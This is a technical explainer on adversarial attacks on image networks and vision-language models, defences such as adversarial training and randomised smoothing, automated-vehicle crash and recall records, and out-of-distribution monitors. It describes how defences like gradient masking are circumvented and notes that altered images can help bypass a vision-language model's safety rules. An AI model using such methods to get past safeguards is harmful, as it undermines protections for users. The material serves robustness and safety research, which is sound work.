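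Gradient attacks need a network's weights, but an attacker can use the weights of a different network, because pictures altered to fool one network often fool others. When Goodfellow and colleagues altered digits using a network trained to resist attacks, an ordinary network got 40.9% of them wrong. When they altered digits using the ordinary network, the resistant network got 19.6% wrong. Other attacks use only the scores that a network returns, not gradients. Keeping the weights secret therefore makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it.

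### Printed patches

An attacker can change what a car's camera sees, but usually can't edit the numbers inside the car's computer. Research mentioned on OpenAI's page shows that adversarial pictures can be printed on ordinary paper. A printed change has to work at different distances and angles, in different lighting, and despite camera noise. Changes of one or two brightness steps often don't, so many physical attacks use larger, visible marks.

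A common form is the *adversarial patch*, which changes only a small area of the picture but can use any colour there. In the linear example, a patch that covers 5% of the picture, or 500 values, and changes each by 0.5 can change the score by 500 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 2.5. This is more than twice the effect of changing the whole picture by 0.01. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) lists successful patch attacks on object detection, traffic sign recognition and steering angle prediction. High robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 is not evidence that a network resists patches, because they exceed that limit by design.

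### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason as linear classifiers. Designers choose operations such as ReLU because they behave almost linearly, which makes training easier. Many tiny changes to the input can then add up to a large change in the output, as in a weighted sum.

The success of the gradient sign method supports this, since the method relies on the network being roughly linear over the step. For a purely linear classifier, it finds the worst possible change exactly. One such classifier, which distinguished 3s from 7s, had an error rate of 1.6% that rose to 99% on altered digits. Goodfellow and colleagues also found that radial basis function networks, whose response weakens with distance from the training points, were much less vulnerable.

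*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the basic assumption of the linear explanation by finding where a network switches from one linear formula to another as a picture changes. The altered pictures and the originals lay in different linear regions, and there were significantly more switches in the gradient sign direction than in a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption. That may be too strong, because a function can switch formulas many times and still stay close to a straight line. But the result does rule out the simplest version of the explanation.

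*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) offers an alternative, geometric explanation. If the training pictures hardly vary in some direction, the boundary between two classes can tilt towards the data along that direction without causing training errors. A small change in that direction, which doesn't occur in ordinary pictures, then moves a picture across the boundary.

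### Patterns that people don't use

The network may have correctly learned faint patterns in pictures that predict the label but that people don't notice. If so, an attacker can change those patterns without changing anything a person would look at.

Suppose 10,000 faint features each average +0.03 for a 30 speed-limit sign and −0.03 for an 80 sign, with a standard deviation of 1. Each feature alone identifies the sign correctly only 51% of the time. If the features vary independently, their average has a standard deviation of just 0.01 and is right 99.87% of the time. An attacker who shifts each feature by 0.06 toward the wrong sign reverses the average, and a network that relies on it drops to 0.13% accuracy. If the visible digits are right 90% of the time and hard to alter, a network that relies on them instead stays 90% accurate under attack. Ordinary training favors the faint features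 because they are more accurate on ordinary pictures.

The best-known evidence that these alterations contain patterns typical of the wrong class is a 2019 experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They altered pictures slightly so that a network classified each one as something else, then labelled each picture with that new class. To a person, almost all the labels were wrong. A new network trained only on these pictures still classified ordinary test pictures far better than chance, so it must have learned patterns typical of the new classes from the alterations. Yin and colleagues found that networks can classify pictures from fine detail that people barely see, which also suggests that the alterations can contain such patterns.

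If this explanation were complete, networks trained to resist attacks should respond to pictures more as people do. Reznik and colleagues cite some evidence for this from studies in which pictures designed to influence resistant networks also influenced people and the brain responses of monkeys. But their own experiment found a limit to the similarity. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two resistant networks disagreed (one might favour "lion" and the other "garbage truck"), and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four networks matched people's choices about half the time (48.6–51.3%), while the majority choice of the other participants matched them 85.0–86.8% of the time.

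Each picture was designed to make two networks disagree, and people had to side with one of them, so the four rates had to average 50%. That makes the 50% weaker evidence against the networks than it looks. A fairer test used 17 other resistant networks that had not been used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. These networks therefore still seem to rely partly on patterns that people don't use, at least on pictures chosen to cause disagreement.

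### High dimensions

Because of geometry alone, most pictures are close to one that the network gets wrong. Suppose a picture has 10,000 values, and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to each. A typical noisy copy is at a distance of 0.1 × √10,000 = 10 from the original, where distance is the square root of the summed squares of the changes. If the network gets 1% of these copies wrong and the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, the nearest error is only 2.33 × 0.1, or about 0.23, from the original. Spread evenly over the picture, that is a change of 0.0023 per value.

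A theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality shows that at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, whatever the shape of the boundary. Even if the network got only one noisy copy in a million wrong, that distance would rise only to 0.48.

Goodfellow and colleagues' control experiments fit the geometric argument. Training a digit network on random noise left its error rate on gradient sign pictures at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, compared with 89.4% without noise. But the argument applies to any classifier that makes some errors on noisy pictures, so it doesn't explain why networks are so much easier to fool than people. It is also compatible with both other explanations, which concern where the boundary lies and why.

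### Adversarial training

The most successful defence is to attack the network during training and teach it the right answers. Madry and colleagues put this in its standard form:

min over weights of the average of [ max over changes within ε of L(x + change, y) ]

For each batch, the training program first searches for the change that raises the loss most (the inner maximum), then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures (the outer minimum). It has to repeat the search for every batch because each adjustment changes the network's weak points.

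Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on both ordinary digits and digits altered by a one-step attack, giving each half the weight in the loss. The error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the network's average confidence in its remaining errors was still 81.4%. They tested it with the same kind of attack used in training, so these results are weak evidence of how it would handle stronger attacks.

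One-step training takes little compute but can collapse, leaving a network that resists one-step attacks but not iterated ones. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) found that its basic one-step method collapsed in half the runs on CIFAR-10. With an added safeguard, none of four runs collapsed, and robust accuracy averaged 50.45% at ε = 8/255 for a small ResNet-18. The only better result in its comparison came from a multi-step method that needs several times as much compute. A three-step attack needs three gradient calculations before the one that updates the weights, so training takes roughly four times as long.

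The defence also costs ordinary accuracy. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 resistant networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with ordinary ones. Averages for three of its four tracks were:

| Data | ε | Ordinary accuracy of resistant networks | Gap to an ordinary network of the same or similar design |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 87.5% | −7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 66.6% | −17.5 points |
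| ImageNet | 4/255 | 73.1% | −8.5 points |

For about half the networks, Bunzel had no published figure for the exact design and used the figure for a related design. The ImageNet comparisons are all exact matches, but some use older training recipes for the ordinary networks, so the real gap may be larger. Accuracy on other kinds of damage can fall too, as it did on low-contrast pictures in Yin and colleagues' tests.

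### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* gives a guarantee, unlike adversarial training, where a better attack might still find an error. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise of size σ to every value, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common label.

Suppose a share p of all possible noisy copies get the label "stop", with p above one half. If an attacker moves the picture a distance r, the cloud of noisy copies moves by r too, but still overlaps with the old one. In the worst case the "stop" region has a flat edge at right angles to the move, and the share falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. "Stop" keeps its majority as long as

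r < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, no change smaller than 0.32 can alter the answer, whatever method the attacker uses. With p = 0.99, the limit is 0.58. The system has to estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. Even if the network classifies all 1,000 copies in a sample as "stop", the system can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.993, which gives a limit of 0.62.

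These distances are short. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a distance of 0.32 spread evenly changes each value by about a fifth of one brightness step. Changing every value by 4/255 gives a distance of 6.1. A larger σ extends the guarantee only if the network still recognises the noisier copies, and the added noise hides detail, which lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures too. Running a network a thousand times per picture may also be too slow for a car.

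### Defences that failed under better attacks

Many published defences looked strong only because the attacks used to test them were weak. Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 and used it to re-test more than 50 published models. The models' accuracy under attack was often more than 10 percentage points lower than the original papers had reported.

A typical failure of a defence is *gradient masking*. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of 16 levels before the network receives it. A tiny change in a pixel usually disappears after rounding, so the gradient for that pixel is zero and the gradient sign method can't determine which way to change it. The attack fails and the measured robust accuracy is high, but other altered inputs can still cause errors. An attacker who knows about the rounding can find them by ignoring it when computing the gradient, using another network's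 gradient, or searching without gradients.

Defences that add random noise can fail in a similar way. An attacker can get a useful gradient by averaging over many random draws, even though the gradient from a single draw is misleading. A fair test therefore has to use an attack designed with knowledge of the defence.

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) tested ways to defend vision-language models against altered pictures. Earlier work had reported that a model resisted such pictures better if its text prompt warned of possible tampering, but under a stronger attack the gains for ordinary models were marginal. Adding noise to the pictures worked better, raising near-zero scores to levels comparable with those of specially trained models, even when the attacker averaged over many noisy versions. The noise did not help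 against attackers with full knowledge of the system, and Malik and colleagues recommend it only where the attacker lacks that knowledge.

### Robust accuracy so far

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reported in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that the best ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 100%, while the best robust accuracy barely exceeded 70%. In Bunzel's collection, whose newest networks date from 2024, the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 75.28% when each pixel value can change by at most 8/255. The network that achieved it has an ordinary accuracy of 93.6%. The highest robust accuracy is 44.78% on CIFAR-100 at the same limit, and 62.12% on ImageNet at a limit of 4/255.

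Larger networks and more data have raised robust accuracy on ImageNet. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained a network with a billion weights on about a billion pictures. Its ordinary accuracy was 83.9% and its robust accuracy was 71.0%. When the limit applied to the sum of all the changes instead of the largest one, its accuracy was 46.7%, so resistance to one kind of change only partly carries over to others. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, reached 71.54% robust accuracy using computer-generated training pictures. At that level, an attacker can still get a wrong answer on more than a quarter of the pictures with changes that people would hardly notice.

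In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues ask whether large training sets of computer-generated pictures resemble the test pictures so closely that they inflate scores on the RobustBench leaderboard. If so, the networks would do worse on new pictures than their scores suggest.

### Vision-language models

Attacks on a model that answers questions about pictures can do more than cause a wrong label. An altered picture can make the model describe things that aren't there, or help bypass its rules against harmful answers. Malik and colleagues tested the 7-billion-weight version of LLaVA-1.5, an open model that combines CLIP's image network with a language model. They used 500 pictures from each of four question-answering datasets, with ε = 8/255.

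| Version | Ordinary pictures | Single attack | Stronger combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP image network | 54.6% | 12.5% | 0% |
| CLIP adjusted to resist attacks (FARE) | 48.5% | 25.9% | 14.2% |
| Image network pretrained on altered pictures | 51.9% | 32.5% | 25.9% |
| The same, plus adversarial training of the language part | 49.4% | 34.0% | 30.2% |

Even in the best result, in the last row, an attack makes about two fifths of the correct answers wrong. The success of adversarial training depended heavily on the image network it started from. When Malik and colleagues applied it to the version with the standard CLIP image network, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 54.5% to 36.5%, and accuracy under the combined attack was still zero. They suggest that the training can't work if the image features it builds on are fragile.

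LLaVA-1.5 is small and old compared with the leading models of late 2026, so these percentages may not apply to them. But larger models still have this problem, and *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) notes that altered pictures can cause errors even in closed-source models, whose weights the attacker can't see.

### Inside or outside the distribution?

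Researchers disagree about whether adversarial inputs are out of distribution (OOD). Guérin and colleagues list them as one of three kinds of OOD input, along with novel classes and covariate shift, and a third of the OOD test sets in their experiments consist of attacks. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, instead call attacks a known source of errors inside the distribution. The two papers share three authors. Schotschneider and colleagues treat attacks as a separate problem from both OOD inputs and ordinary errors.

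Both positions are reasonable, because an altered picture can be judged by its appearance or by how often such pictures occur. It is within ε of an ordinary picture, has the same correct label and looks the same to a person, so by appearance it belongs with the training data. But ordinary cameras practically never produce such pictures, so by frequency it is very far out of distribution. In the linear example, random changes of 0.01 typically move the score by 0.01, while deliberate changes of the same size move it by 1.0, a hundred times as much.

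Whether an altered picture is unlike the training data also depends on where one measures the difference. Malik and colleagues compared CLIP's features for altered pictures and their originals, using a similarity measure that is 1 when the features point in the same direction. The similarity was only 0.53 for CLIP, although the pictures looked alike, and about 0.95 for their most resistant model. The same attack can therefore leave a picture's pixels close to the training data while moving its features far away in one network but not in another.

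Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, derive a measure for shifts in general that counts only the part of a shift along directions to which the network is sensitive. In a simple two-dimensional test, the prediction error depended strongly on the direction of the shift, while a score based only on how probable the inputs were hardly changed. The gradient sign method deliberately chooses the most sensitive direction, so a tiny shift is enough to cause an error.

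Whether attacks are classified as out-of-distribution (OOD) affects what a monitor should examine. Dario and colleagues want OOD monitors to examine only the input, for example its brightness or contrast. Because attacks barely change those properties, the researchers assign attacks to monitors that examine the network's internal values or outputs. Guérin and colleagues would judge either kind of monitor by whether it rejects wrong answers, which makes the classification less important.

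Dario and colleagues define an attack as a change that people can't see, and their argument works only for such changes. A stop sign with a printed patch on it looks different from the signs in the training data, so a check on the input alone might detect it. The check would then have to distinguish the patch from a harmless sticker, which may look just as unfamiliar but leave the network's answer correct.

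## Recorded failures of automated vehicles

An automated vehicle's *perception* software finds objects in the sensor data, labels them and tracks them over time. Its *prediction* software estimates where each object will go, and its *planning* software chooses the car's path and speed. A labeling error does harm only if it changes what the car does, and the car can also do the wrong thing without any labeling error. The record of a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, is one of the few public records detailed enough to show which step failed.

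### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with an experimental driving system built by Uber hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a dry, well-lit road. There was no crosswalk. The operator, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the events from the car's own data. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

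| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | None |
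| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency but holds back from braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel |

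The small drop in speed before the emergency came from a right turn that the car had already planned.

Radar detected the woman early, when the car was about 107 metres away, and the system reported no sensor faults. The software had a "pedestrian" label, so she did not belong to a novel class, although a person pushing a bicycle has features of both a pedestrian and a cyclist. The NTSB does not describe the training data, so the record does not show how much she differed from it.

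### How a changing label hid her movement

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its label. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", so it treated them as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's past positions.

Suppose a pedestrian is 6.0 metres to the left of a car's path and, half a second later, 5.3 metres. She is approaching at 1.4 metres a second and will reach the path in another 3.8 seconds. If the software changes her label at the second measurement, it loses the first position and has no record of her moving. In Tempe the software changed the pedestrian's label repeatedly, so it kept losing the evidence that she was walking into the road. The label "bicycle" was nearly right, but it led the software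 to predict that she would move along the next lane.

Even the correct label might not have been enough, because the software never assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's movement only if it kept the "pedestrian" label long enough to measure that movement.

The design had this gap even though the situation was not rare. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber trained them to expect it. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

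### Why the car didn't brake

Uber had capped the system's deceleration at 7 m/s² and the rate at which deceleration could increase at 5 m/s³. If avoiding a crash required exceeding these limits, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber said the delay was meant to keep false alarms from causing needless extreme manoeuvres. If the car still couldn't avoid the crash within the limits after that second, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

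The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much each error mattered. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact and could have stopped in about 42 metres within its braking limits. At 1.2 seconds it was only about 22 metres away, and braking at once within the same limits would have lowered the impact speed only from 39 to about 35 mph. The one-second delay in braking therefore made little difference by itself, because the late prediction had already left the car too close to stop. If braking could have built up four times as fast, as Uber later allowed, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

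Volvo's own emergency braking, which was off while Uber's system drove, might have prevented the crash. In Volvo's simulations of 20 versions of the woman's movements, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked ideally. A British research centre also tested a standard car on a closed course, using a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

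The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's inadequate safety management, Arizona's weak oversight, and the woman's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs, as contributing factors. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Uber stopped its road tests the day after the crash. It resumed them in December 2018 on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph. By then it had changed the software to keep an object's past positions when the label changes, to consider that pedestrians may cross anywhere, and to brake without the one-second delay. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash. This is good evidence that the changes address this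 crash, but only weakly suggests that the software can handle other unexpected situations, because Uber made the changes knowing how this crash happened.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software steers and brakes under a driver's supervision. In mid-2021 Tesla began to phase out radar and rely on cameras alone. At the same time, it added software meant to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver.

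In October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software after four crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no warning until just before the crash. In some of the crashes revealed by Tesla's answers to NHTSA, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

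Missing a vehicle ahead is a perception failure, which glare or fog can cause by obscuring the visual information the network needs. The warning software, a second safeguard, failed in the same conditions. NHTSA has not published a timeline like the one for Tempe, so it isn't clear how early the cameras stopped detecting the other vehicles, or whether the cars would have braked in time if detection had continued.

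Tesla began work on an update to the warning software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA had no information on when Tesla deployed the update or which cars have it. In April 2025 Tesla also said that a new way of reading the cameras, "direct photon counting", removes the effect of glare. Reading the sensor's signal more directly could recover detail that the camera's processing discards, but not light that fog blocked or detail lost when the sensor reached its maximum.

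In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it closes a case or seeks a recall. NHTSA (2026) estimates that the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles. The case was still open in July, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026). NHTSA had sent Tesla 24 requests for information, with answers due by 12 August and fines of up to $27,874 a day for failing to respond. The agency sought an internal document whose title translates roughly as "Radar saves us", and it was examining a 2024 change that turned the warning from red to yellow and removed its sound. It doesn't seem to have announced a decision since.

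### Waymo and the closed lanes

Waymo's taxis have no driver, so nobody in the car is responsible for correcting a mistake. On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed two recalls, each of which appears to cover its whole self-driving fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

The first recall concerns Waymo cars that drove into closed freeway lanes. This happened eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more cars did so on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the last three cars entered lanes marked with cones only days after Waymo had updated its software to reduce the problem. Another car briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California then banned Waymo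 from its freeways, and the company suspended freeway trips nationwide.

Wilkins quotes the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. The wording covers both perception and the response to it, and doesn't give the share of each. An earlier recall, in June, provides more detail. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes two groups of incidents:

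- In April, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. This is a perception failure, but the work was planned in advance, so better maps or closure data might also have prevented it.
- On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo attributes this to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, to failing to recognise the construction zone, or to both.

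If a car recognised the cones but moved into the closed lane to avoid something else, the error was in its planning rather than its perception. Waymo's remedy addressed both kinds of error. It improved the recognition of construction zones, changed their priority, made cars slow down when they might be in one, and gave the company better information about planned closures. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, but the incidents behind the November recall began in October.

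The second November recall concerns intersections where police direct traffic. According to Rivers, Waymo's cars failed to stay stopped when officers signalled them to. It is unclear from public accounts whether the software missed the officer, misread the gesture, or recognised it and followed the traffic light anyway. A green light looks the same when an officer is holding up a hand, but the car should stay stopped. Cones similarly change how a car should treat a lane. A car can therefore recognise every object in the scene and still make a mistake if its planning software gives precedence to the wrong one.

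A Waymo spokesperson called the recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" as the company moves into more complex driving, and said its cars make roads safer.

### Different situations, different faults

Two earlier recalls seem to involve how the cars responded more than what they detected. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus and then drove on too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes cars that detected a flooded lane and slowed down but might not stop.

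| Recall | Vehicles | Situation | Likely source of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | School bus with flashing lights or extended stop arm | Mostly the response, though the cars may have lost track of the signals |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Flooded lane on a faster road | The response |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Freeway construction zone | Perception, planning or both, and perhaps map data |
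| November 2026 | 4,488 | Closed freeway lane | Perception and the response |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Police hand signals | Unclear |

The growing numbers are only a rough measure of the service's growth, because the recalls cover different sets of vehicles. The June recall, for example, covers only fifth-generation cars that can drive on freeways without a driver.

While it worked on better remedies, Waymo repeatedly narrowed the *operational design domain* (ODD), the stated conditions under which the system is meant to work. It tightened the weather limits and updated its maps after the flood incidents, restricted freeway driving after the construction-zone incidents in April and again after those in May, and suspended freeway trips in November. Narrowing the ODD prevents errors without requiring the software to recognise anything new, but it works only if Waymo knows in advance where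 difficult situations will occur, and police can start directing traffic at almost any intersection.

### How often does this happen?

None of these records includes the mileage or encounter counts needed to calculate a reliable failure rate. In Tempe, 50,000 trips around an 11.2-mile loop would total about 560,000 miles. One death in that distance is statistically consistent with a true rate from one per 100,000 miles to one per 22 million. Choosing the route because a death happened there also makes the rate look higher than it would across all of Uber's testing.

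Calculating Tesla's crash rate in glare, fog or dust requires the number of miles FSD drove in those conditions, which NHTSA doesn't give. If they made up 1% of FSD's miles, the rate would be 100 times the figure obtained by dividing the nine crashes by all its miles. The count of nine may also be too low, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented the company from identifying crashes consistently.

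Waymo's 11 closed-lane incidents happened within 40 days. The failure rate would be about 1% if its cars encountered 1,000 closed lanes in that time, or about 0.01% if they encountered 100,000. Rivers also mentions Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That could be true even if the cars handle closed lanes badly, because closed lanes are a small part of driving and none of the 11 incidents caused a collision.

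The incidents are also not independent, because cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same situation. This may have happened with the seven cars on 18 May. A fleet can therefore go for months without an error of this kind and then make several in one day.

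## How detectors flag unfamiliar inputs, and which they miss

Most detectors for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs compute a *score*, a single number for how strange the input looks, and flag the input if its score passes a *threshold*. Engineers often have to choose the threshold using familiar inputs alone, because they don't know what the unfamiliar ones will look like.

### Scores, thresholds and alarms

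The *detection rate* is the share of OOD inputs that raise an alarm, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of in-distribution inputs that do. A stricter threshold raises both, from 0% when the detector flags nothing to 100% when it flags everything.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a detector's scores rank unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones, independent of any particular threshold. It equals the probability that a random out-of-distribution input gets a higher anomaly score than a random in-distribution one. The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold changes. An AUROC below 0.5 means that familiar inputs tend to get higher anomaly scores than unfamiliar ones. A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless if its threshold is badly placed.

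Many papers also set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, then report the share of OOD inputs that pass too. They call this share "FPR95", where FPR stands for false positive rate. The name is confusing because papers on safety monitors often use "false positive" for the opposite mistake, a false alarm.

### Four scores for the same signs

Suppose a network classifies speed-limit signs as 30 or 80 km/h, and its last hidden layer has only two features, which also serve as the logits for 30 and 80. In the training pictures, the features average (6, 2) for 30 signs and (2, 6) for 80 signs. Within each class, the features vary independently, with a standard deviation of 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

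The *maximum softmax probability* is the network's confidence:

max_k p(k|x)

A low value counts as strange. The *energy* score, from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), uses the logits f_k directly:

E(x) = −ln Σ_k exp(f_k(x))

Energy-based detectors flag inputs with high energy as unfamiliar. Adding 5 to every logit lowers the energy by 5 but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so energy keeps information about the logits' overall level that softmax discards. *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O* (2022) explains that developers who have some out-of-distribution examples can also fine-tune the network to widen the energy gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

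The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far the features z are from the nearest class average μ_c, relative to the usual spread of the features. In its squared form it is

M(x) = min_c (z − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)ᵀ

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. With independent features, this is the sum of the squared distances in standard deviations. An input with features (4.5, 0) is 1.5 standard deviations from the 30 average on the first feature and 4 on the second, so M = 1.5² + 4² = 18.25.

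A *box monitor* stores a range for each feature. Henzinger and colleagues build one by running the training pictures through the network, keeping those it classifies correctly, and recording each feature's lowest and highest values for each class. For example, the box for 30 signs might run from 4 to 8 on the first feature and from 1 to 3 on the second. In use, the monitor raises an alarm if any feature falls outside its range for the class the network chose.

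*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) uses boxes rather than more complicated shapes, such as polyhedra, partly because they take little computation to build and check and little memory to store. For 43 classes and 128 features, a monitor with one box per class needs only 11,008 numbers.

Here are the four scores for two known signs and two signs from a novel class:

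| Sign | Features | Confidence | Energy | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Inside the box? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 30 | (6.5, 2) | 0.99 | −6.51 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Smudged 30 | (4.2, 3) | 0.77 | −4.46 | 7.24 | Yes |
| Faint 40 | (4.5, 0) | 0.99 | −4.51 | 18.25 | No |
| Clear 40 | (6, 2.5) | 0.97 | −6.03 | 1.00 | Yes |

Confidence is lowest for the smudged 30, a known sign, and is the same for the faint 40 as for the clear 30. Pairing each novel sign with each known one gives four pairs. Confidence is lower for the novel sign in one pair and tied in another, which counts as half, so its AUROC is 1.5/4, or 0.375. Energy ranks two pairs correctly (0.5) and the Mahalanobis distance ranks three (0.75). No threshold on any of these three scores can flag the clear 40 without also flagging the smudged 30. The box monitor flags only the faint 40.

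### Rebuilt pictures and lists of words

Some detectors examine the picture without using the classifier. For example, developers can train an autoencoder to compress and rebuild pictures of familiar signs, then score each new picture by how much it differs from its copy. The autoencoder should copy unfamiliar pictures badly. But it may copy an all-black frame almost perfectly, because the frame has no detail to lose, and it may copy a familiar sign badly when the background is cluttered.

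Vision-language models make other scores possible. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection*, describe two that need no further training. If s_k is the similarity between the picture and the phrase for class k, and τ is a temperature, usually 0.01, the first score, MCM, is the ordinary confidence over the known classes:

MCM(x) = max_k exp(s_k/τ) / Σ_known exp(s_j/τ)

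The second, NegLabel, adds thousands of *negative labels*, words chosen for being unlike any known class. It measures the share of the total that the known classes receive:

NegLabel(x) = Σ_known exp(s_j/τ) / Σ_known and negative exp(s_j/τ)

The kangaroo picture from the earlier example had a similarity of 0.12 with the phrase for a stop sign and 0.10 with the one for a speed limit sign, so its MCM score is 0.88. If the negative labels include "dog", with a similarity of 0.15, the NegLabel score is 0.05 and the detector flags the picture. The list needs a word that fits the picture better than the known classes do, even if it isn't the right word.

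### Three monitors in 79 tests

In their 2021 benchmark, Ferreira and colleagues tested three monitors on a LeNet, a small network with about 100,000 weights and a design from the 1990s. ALOOC examines the network's input and uses reconstruction error. A box monitor examines the network's internal values. ODIN examines the output, using the network's confidence after slightly altering the picture and dividing the logits by a temperature of 1,000. Each of the 79 test datasets mixed familiar pictures with one kind of OOD input.

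The main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient between the alarms and the truth. It is 1 if the monitor is always right, 0 if it does no better than chance and −1 if it is always wrong. Some of the results were:

| OOD inputs | Monitor | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian signs | Reconstruction | 51% | 50% | 0.01 |
| Belgian signs | Box | 90% | 61% | 0.23 |
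| Belgian signs | ODIN | 100% | 99% | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10 pictures altered by a gradient sign attack | Reconstruction | 71% | 89% | −0.23 |
| German signs in heavy fog | Reconstruction | 71% | 93% | −0.28 |
| German signs in heavy snow | Reconstruction | 71% | 0% | 0.81 |

On novel classes, the correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.23. The paper concludes that the monitors are "no more accurate than a random monitor". The box monitor did slightly better than that, because it flagged 90% of the Belgian signs and 61% of the familiar ones, while a random monitor would flag both at the same rate. But few engineers would install a monitor that flags most familiar signs.

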